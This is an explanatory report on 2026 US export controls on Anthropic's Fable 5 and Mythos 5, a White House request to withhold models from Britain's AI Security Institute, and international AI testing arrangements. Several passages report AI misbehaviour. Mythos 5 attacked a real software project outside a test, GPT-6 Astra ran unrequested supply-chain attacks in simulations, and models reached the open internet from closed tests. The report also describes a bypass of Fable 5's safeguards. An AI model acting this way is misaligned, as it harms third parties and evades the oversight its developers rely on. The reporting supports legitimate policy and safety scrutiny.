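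Anthropic writes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that before Fable 5's release, the US government, UK AISI and private groups spent thousands of hours over a period of weeks trying to get around the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government then approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

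An administration official gave a different account in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if the approval came before 9 June and officials asked for the pause afterwards, once they had heard of a weakness in the safeguards. Both sources were anonymous, and each account favours the side it came from.

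### The letter of 12 June

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, as a letter from Lutnick to Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter required a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

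The department didn't publish the letter when it sent it, and Hoefer noted three days later that the text still wasn't public. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from copies that reporters saw. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress had to ask Lutnick to confirm which legal powers he had used (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Britain did publish its notice about the Manchester licence, though the notice explained very little.

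### The legal basis

Lutnick cited the 2018 Act's provision on emerging technologies and the rule on military-intelligence users. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used the provision before. On the rule, Lutnick wrote that he feared the models could end up with military-intelligence users in China or Russia.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that this fear had some factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. But the military intelligence rule covers particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country, including close allies. The lawyers found no precedent for applying it this broadly.

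It's also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software wasn't an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. This suggests the bill's sponsors didn't think BIS already had that authority.

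Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick's withdrawal of the directive left the court nothing to overturn, so whether the department had that authority may well stay unresolved until he or a successor issues another one.

No other department formally reviewed the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but don't have to sign off on "is-informed" letters, the kind Lutnick had sent. That doesn't fully answer the four members of Congress, who had asked about the power over emerging technologies. They read that power as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the Commerce Department identifies a technology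 as emerging. If Kessler is right, the Commerce Department can cut off foreign access to a model worldwide with less consultation than it needs to license a shipment of infrared cameras.

### Why Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality

Users send text to Fable 5 over the internet and receive replies from a data centre, without downloading the model. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the difficulty to this arrangement. Companies such as Anthropic typically keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on servers in the United States, so only the use of the model crosses a border.

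Anthropic could have enforced a rule about location more easily, because an internet address shows roughly where a user is, though people can disguise it. But the directive also covered deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States, and an address doesn't show citizenship, so Anthropic would have had to distinguish a Brazilian student in Boston from her American roommate.

Business customers make the problem harder. Suppose an American software company builds Fable 5 into an accounting program. When a bookkeeper uses the program, Anthropic receives a request from the software company's account and can identify the company but not the bookkeeper. Some requests come from automated agents running without a person present. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists embedded tools and agents among the routes companies would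 need to check. To comply fully, Anthropic would have needed proof of status from every user, and its business customers would have had to collect the same proof from their staff and clients.

The Energy Department can check the nationality of foreign scientists because they apply before they visit its laboratories, but Anthropic had to act the same evening, with a model already on public sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access to the models, to cut off all users in all regions.

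The directive was probably a little narrower than Anthropic described. The company wrote of "foreign nationals", but Lutnick used the term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders under the export regulations. Dean Ball, a former White House official, warned Americans to expect to prove their citizenship before using the models. A green card would presumably have been enough, but Anthropic would still have had to check it.

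Reddie raises the possibility that cutting off every user also served a political purpose. The shutdown gave American customers a reason to complain to Washington, but Anthropic had little choice on the first night. Over the following two weeks, it might have readmitted some American organisations, but only if they could keep the models away from their own foreign staff. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* relays Bloomberg reporting that some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview throughout.

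### The reported bypass

Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how someone could exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with senior officials. In Congress, Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report about Jassy, but said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that does these evaluations.

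Anthropic replied that the technique exposed one borderline behaviour and did not unlock the wide range of hacking help that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The company later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the one demonstration of an attack.

The company also called the process unfair. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and by that evening officials had provided only spoken evidence. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants that power set out in a statute and exercised through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed the company hadn't responded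 seriously when the problem came up.

Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had a large financial stake. Still, much outside opinion supported the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, which they said made it harder to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the unit Kessler pointed to considered the safeguards strong, even though their weakness had prompted the order. Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's opinion, and the White House had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

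Whether Anthropic's comparison with other models matters depends on what the government is trying to control. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under the first, officials ask whether a model adds to what attackers can already do, so a weakness that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason to restrict it. Under the second, a dangerous ability is reason enough to restrict a model, whatever other models can do, because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. The second approach is easier to administer, and the argument for it is serious. But the Commerce Department left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on sale, though by Anthropic's account it could do the same things, so officials weren't applying that approach consistently either.

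The best argument for the order is that it gave the government time to prepare. Fable 5's safeguards were holding back the abilities of Mythos 5, and three days after the launch nobody could be sure that the next bypass would be as narrow as this one. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks. But barring foreigners was an odd way to gain that time, since a criminal in the United States could use the same bypass. The directive didn't restrict American users, who lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else.

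Other explanations are harder to judge. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

Anthropic had also been feuding with the Pentagon, which declared it a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that he had been right to throw Anthropic out. The feud may have made officials less patient with Anthropic without being the reason they issued the order, since Lutnick withdrew it within three weeks and the White House soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

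### The talks and the withdrawal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On Monday 15 June they went to the Commerce Department, where Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, joined them. According to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

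On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The exemption also covered the organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

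As a result, for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could legally use the version of the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more. The letter also shows that the nationality rule was of little practical use. Even for a short list of vetted American organisations, officials chose to trust the organisation and stop sorting its employees by nationality.

Lutnick withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

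Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the technique Amazon found in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft rates a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. In June the company and the government had no agreed scale, so they had no common way to settle whether Amazon's finding was minor.

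Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the models' safeguards, and to lend staff to help with the tests. It will set aside computing power for government research as well. Some of this continues what Anthropic was already doing. But Trump's executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing, and the government gained this wider access to unreleased models while an export-licence requirement was keeping two of the company's products off the market. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Anthropic would have made the same promises without that requirement.

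### Foreign staff, safety researchers and UK AISI

Safety researchers at AI companies, many of whom come from abroad, need to use their company's models, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets. LBC named three prominent people at Anthropic who were born outside the United States, including co-founder Chris Olah and the philosopher Amanda Askell. Reuters couldn't establish their citizenship, and a company spokesperson declined to say whether such staff would lose access.

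Any Anthropic employee who counted as a foreign person legally needed a licence to use Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. No public account describes how Anthropic applied this rule internally, or any safety research that stopped because of it. If Anthropic did shut out foreign staff, it may have lost help from some of the people best able to fix the weakness that worried the government. Researchers outside the company lost access to both models along with everyone else, but they could still use Anthropic's older models.

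A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lutnick's directive, as worded, had no exception for allied governments, so Anthropic would have needed a licence before the institute could continue using either model. No public source shows whether the institute lost access between 12 and 30 June, or whether it had already finished its tests.

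The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for a British exemption over the weekend after the order, and that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of a special arrangement. The article doesn't mention a separate request for the institute. It reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled without warning, although few of them can have come to depend on a model that had been public for three days.

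The order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out, even though the United States had reason to support their work. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI models.

Foreign organisations still had to wait for Mythos 5 after the legal restriction ended. Anthropic restored it first to some American organisations and said it was coordinating with the government on access for Glasswing's other partners, including those abroad. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models, although Anthropic had earlier planned to add 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme.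 The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Some of that time may have been spent on ordinary contract terms, but a foreign partner that needs Washington's agreement can wait a long time without anyone formally refusing it.

### White House decisions on customer access

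OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' names with officials, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners, which would mean that officials could have rejected them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called the limited launch "bad news". By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress. The think tank sees the episode as a step towards government approval of new models.

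The administration used no export order against OpenAI, which had just seen Anthropic, its closest rival, lose two products overnight. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the process in Trump's executive order. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, publicly opposed the restrictions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes him warning that the administration was departing from its own strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

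On 17 July CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations could get early access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), relaying the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the companies had previously made that choice themselves. Under a programme called Gold Eagle, a central government body would approve partners before they could join a launch, according to Quartz (2026). CNBC relied on anonymous sources, and the White House described participation as voluntary. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can volunteer for a process in which officials then choose its partners.

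The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June is firmer evidence, because in it the government named who could use Mythos 5. For GPT-5.6, the government decided when the public could have the model and at least saw the list of those who got it first. This was still well short of choosing every customer, since anyone could buy access to Fable 5 from 1 July and the limit on GPT-5.6 lasted less than two weeks. Officials mainly decided who got the most capable models early and how long everyone else waited.

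On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and accepted the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration didn't plan to publish the framework. The list of trusted partners wasn't public either, so a foreign testing body that wanted early access to a model couldn't see who had been accepted.

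## The US request to withhold models from Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of that month without letting the institute test it first. On 12 October a British minister announced that the institute would keep its early access. Nobody has published the request or cited a legal basis for it.

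### How UK AISI gets access to new models

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the speed of AI development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the new body that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park.

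Developers choose whether to let the institute test their models. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers before and after release, and had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament reproduces the answer). The institute also examines safeguards and suggests fixes. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister credited its findings with "tangible changes" to models before release. That is the government's own assessment, but it is supported by the companies' launch documents, which list flaws the institute found.

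With early access, the institute can do more than an ordinary customer: it can report a flaw before the public gets the model, and it can ask the developer to switch off the safeguards to see what the underlying model can do.

Outsiders usually learn about a test only when the institute or the developer writes about it. After Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied in January 2026 that the government doesn't give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament.

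### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models try to break into. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, succeeding in three of ten attempts. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but cautioned that its ranges were easier targets than real networks.

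The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its builders didn't plant a way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

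OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at AISI's hardened cyber range. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

The test was easier than a real break-in, partly because no security staff were watching the network and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The institute had also tested the models without their safeguards, so AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't show how the public versions would perform.

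Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI's safety report on the model, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), is dated 17 November, and the institute published its results two weeks later. Early access thus gave the British government its own evidence for a nationwide warning soon after the model went on sale.

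### Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times reported that the company hadn't given the model to UK AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access. The newspaper called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The claim is hard to check while the government won't say what it tests. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) makes the narrower claim that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

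Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. So the government already had some part in deciding who got the model three weeks before Politico's report. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have the new version either.

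The Cabinet Office didn't criticise Anthropic. A spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's latest model, but said it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

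De Zoete's argument works fairly well for measuring how fast AI in general is improving. If two companies' best models have similar abilities, testing one reveals a good deal about the other. The argument works less well for judging how a particular model behaves. During one of the institute's tests in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project outside the simulation. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from partway through, the model attacked in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in other companies' models but more of them in Mythos 5. A test of GPT-6 Astra couldn't have shown whether Mythos 5.1 had inherited these problems.

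### The request

Politico reported that the request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House didn't respond.

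There is good evidence that the White House made the request, but outsiders know little about its terms. None of the reports gives the date of the request, the consequences of ignoring it, or a time limit for the US tests.

The senior official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with America's partners. When a model is good at finding software flaws, agencies can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems before foreign organisations get the model.

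The reports mention no statute or formal order. The request resembled Trump's executive order of 2 June, under which developers can voluntarily give the government a dangerous model for up to 30 days before their "trusted partners" get it. Officials may have treated UK AISI as another partner. Anthropic also knew that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could reimpose the export controls he had withdrawn in June, which gave it a strong reason to comply with an informal request.

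Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says the request led the company to withhold Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but it can only be true if the White House made the request before 1 September, and nobody has said when it did.

OpenAI had given UK AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, the institute published its finding that the model had made unrequested attacks on other people's software projects in 29.2 percent of simulation runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). UK AISI says earlier OpenAI models did this less often. The request evidently didn't stop the institute from publishing results on a model it already had.

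### Whether this had been US policy

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official telling Politico that US review before UK testing had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". This is doubtful because UK AISI had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to the Lords transcript in Westminster Brief, and it tested GPT-6 Astra before release in September.

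These tests don't disprove the claim, because US agencies could have tested each model first. The US government tested Fable 5 before its launch, but Anthropic's account of that testing mentions both governments and doesn't suggest that either had to wait for the other.

The timing casts more doubt on the claim. In late June, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Anthropic had released Fable 5 more than two weeks earlier, so a policy of making such requests probably didn't cover it. Bloomberg also described the September request as a change of policy.

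The official may have meant that since June the White House had wanted US agencies to see each new model first. OpenAI could have followed such a policy with GPT-6 Astra if US agencies finished their tests before UK AISI began, but nobody has published the dates. Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic gave it to American organisations and then launched it without a British test.

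### The British response and the reversal

The report came at an awkward time for the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had met Trump in New York two days earlier and had argued at that week's UN General Assembly that UK AISI should play a leading role in AI safety. He wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" in drawing up global standards. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

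In its statement, the British government called Britain "a world leader in AI security" and said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. It said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone", a line the Cabinet Office had already used when asked about Mythos 5.1. The government did not object to the request in the statement or say whether the institute would get the next model.

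The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the Trump administration had reversed its decision after Narayan lobbied against it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said in a London speech that Britain had worked with the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

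The published confirmation of the reversal therefore comes from a named minister, but he represents Britain, the side that wanted it. Narayan was also cautious about how long the access would last. He told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest generation of models (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

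His wording doesn't settle whether US agencies still get access first. Britain could wait for them and still have early access to a model, as long as the developer didn't release it in the meantime. The White House could also repeat its request as easily as it first made it. A new request might come from a different office, now that Trump has set up his Super Intelligence Force.

The clearest evidence that early access has continued comes from OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 Astra five weeks after the reversal and says UK AISI tested a version before release. UK AISI also kept working with Anthropic, at least on the older model, Mythos 5. On 23 October the two published their reviews of how it had behaved in the July test.

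No public source shows that Anthropic has since supplied Mythos 5.1 to the institute. The institute's December tests covered only OpenAI models, which is weak evidence that it still lacks Mythos 5.1, because it could be testing the model without saying so.

### The case for testing in the United States first

A model that can find flaws in widely used software can find them in US government systems too. US officials have good reason to want those flaws fixed before more people learn about them. Each additional organization that tests the model adds people who could leak a technique and computers that someone could break into.

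UK AISI's record gives this worry some support. After Mythos 5 tried to attack an outside project in July, the institute tightened the security of its tests, and in October it published an update on the changes and the remaining work. But Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed, which suggests that other testers also struggle to contain models. This is a reason to require secure test systems everywhere, including in the United States.

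The US government may have had motives besides security. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI for more than another two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain's regulation of online speech was the real obstacle, but no US official has given that reason.

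The official reason for the request, to secure US systems first, supports a short head start better than a long one. UK AISI reports flaws to the developer, who can fix them for every user, including US agencies. If British testing starts late, the findings may arrive too late for the developer to fix the model before release.

### The cost of a late or missing second test

How much the request limits British testing depends on how long US agencies take and whether the developer waits for the UK test before launching. If a company finished a model six weeks before its planned launch and US agencies used the full 30 days that the June order allows, UK AISI would have 12 days left. The median run of GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy took almost two days. The institute could do several runs at once, but its staff would still need time to understand the results and the company would need time to act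 on them.

The request had no known time limit, and a developer racing a competitor has little reason to postpone a launch for a foreign tester. The developer may therefore release the model without the second test, even though no one has forbidden that test.

UK AISI can test a publicly available model after launch, but only with the public safeguards on unless the developer agrees to switch them off. It can't test a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 at all unless the developer gives it access. Anthropic releases its strongest hacking models only to selected partners, so the institute depends most on the company's cooperation for the models it has most reason to test.

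A US test can't fully replace a British one. The American testing centre has far less money than UK AISI and no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", partly because the British institute has more capacity. The NSA may be better than either body at judging a model's hacking skills, but its tests are secret. Without its own results, Britain's cyber-defence agency would have to base its advice on whatever the US government chose to share.

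Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require a test before a company sells a model in Britain, which would cover a public product such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a law would have done little to get Mythos 5.1 tested, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations.

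The two governments could instead test a model at the same time, along the lines of the collaboration NIST announced in 2024. The developer would then get both sets of findings while it could still change the model. British testers could also agree to keep a dangerous technique secret until US agencies had repaired their systems.

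## Which AI safety arrangements security review can constrain

Besides joint testing, cooperation on AI safety includes outside evaluators working inside labs, researchers in different countries sharing methods, governments telling each other about accidents, and technical talks between Americans and Chinese. Officials can block some of these more easily than others, depending mainly on what the parties exchange. They can easily withhold an unreleased model, but have almost no way to stop researchers from sharing a method once it has been published.

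| Arrangement | What passes between the parties | Power most likely to stop or narrow it | Likelihood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of unreleased models | Access to the model, test questions, results | Informal request to the developer | High for models that are good at hacking, moderate for others |
| Outside evaluators inside a lab | Copies of the model, source code, training data, talks with staff | Deemed-export rule or an "is-informed" letter | Low for Americans, moderate for foreigners |
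| Shared safety research | Papers, software, sometimes computing power | Export controls | Low for published work, high for computing shared with China |
| Incident reports between governments | An account of what an AI system did, perhaps with the flaw it used | Classification | Narrowing likely, a complete stop unlikely |
| Technical work between Americans and Chinese | Test methods, definitions of risk, safeguards | Export controls, visas and funding | High for anything beyond general practices |

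The likelihoods are rough judgements from what officials did in 2026. A serious accident could change them quickly, in either direction.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives this as an example of collaboration, where governments do the work together, as distinct from coordination, where they declare a common goal and pursue it separately.

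Joint testing requires the developer to give the institutes access to a model before release, often with the safeguards off. The institutes may also show each other their test questions and elicitation methods (techniques for getting a model to perform at its best). Someone trying to build or misuse a similar model could learn from all of this.

The easiest way for officials to stop a joint test is to persuade the developer, as the 2026 White House request about British testers shows. This doesn't require them to forbid the institutes anything. An export order would also stop the test, but more forcefully. Secrecy law can rule out part of a test. For example, questions about nuclear weapons design may contain restricted data. The United States can share such data with Britain under a 1958 agreement, but it has no such agreement with Singapore, which also tests AI models.

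Each country that joins a test makes it more informative but gives officials another possible reason to object. Tests that use a public model and public software are the least likely to draw objections. In a pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, with a British testing platform called Inspect and a Singaporean one called Moonshot. Officials had almost nothing to withhold, but a test of a model that is already public comes too late to change its launch.

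### Evaluators inside a lab

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It has also given six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

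OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the evaluation, these groups can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

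This access is still more than a government tester usually gets, and it includes source code, which the deemed-export rule specifically covers. The rule doesn't apply to American evaluators and would rarely require a licence for British ones, but a letter like the one Lutnick sent Anthropic in June could suddenly change that. Apollo and Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work at Anthropic, both started in London. A cautious lab might respond by asking for only American evaluators, and lose some of the people who know the subject best.

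Officials have less power over what the evaluators publish, because classification mostly covers the government's own information. Anthropic has given up its right to block METR's reports. It can request the removal of only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR can tell readers about any removal and whether it agrees. The government could still ask METR to hold a finding back, as it reportedly asked CAISI, but METR would find it easier to refuse.

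At present the companies limit these evaluators more than the government does. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and has run a joint business group with the firm since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone embedded in a lab should have no other significant business with it. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A company could also describe an embarrassing finding as a security matter, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was one.

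### Which research rivals can share

Universities already have rules for working with foreigners, such as checking a partner's military links and looking up items on the export-control list. Bucknall and 21 co-authors, from universities and from think tanks including RAND, argue that few of these rules address the particular features of a technology. They identify four risks in AI safety research with a rival:

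- The work could make AI systems in general more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up with the leader, through the results themselves or through knowledge and equipment shared along the way.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Two governments that study how AI might attack power grids may have to describe their own grids.
- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

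They then compare four areas of research. They judge two of them, verification and shared protocols, to be less risky than infrastructure and evaluation.

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The checker learns whether the claim is true and needn't learn how to build anything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips will also see its locks and cameras, and a partner who helps design the checking equipment might build in a way to cheat. To counter cheating, Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the equipment in public and paying rewards to people who find flaws.

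Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's weights. They mostly record what all sides already know, so they reveal little and don't advance the technology. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have long used standards bodies to favour their own products.

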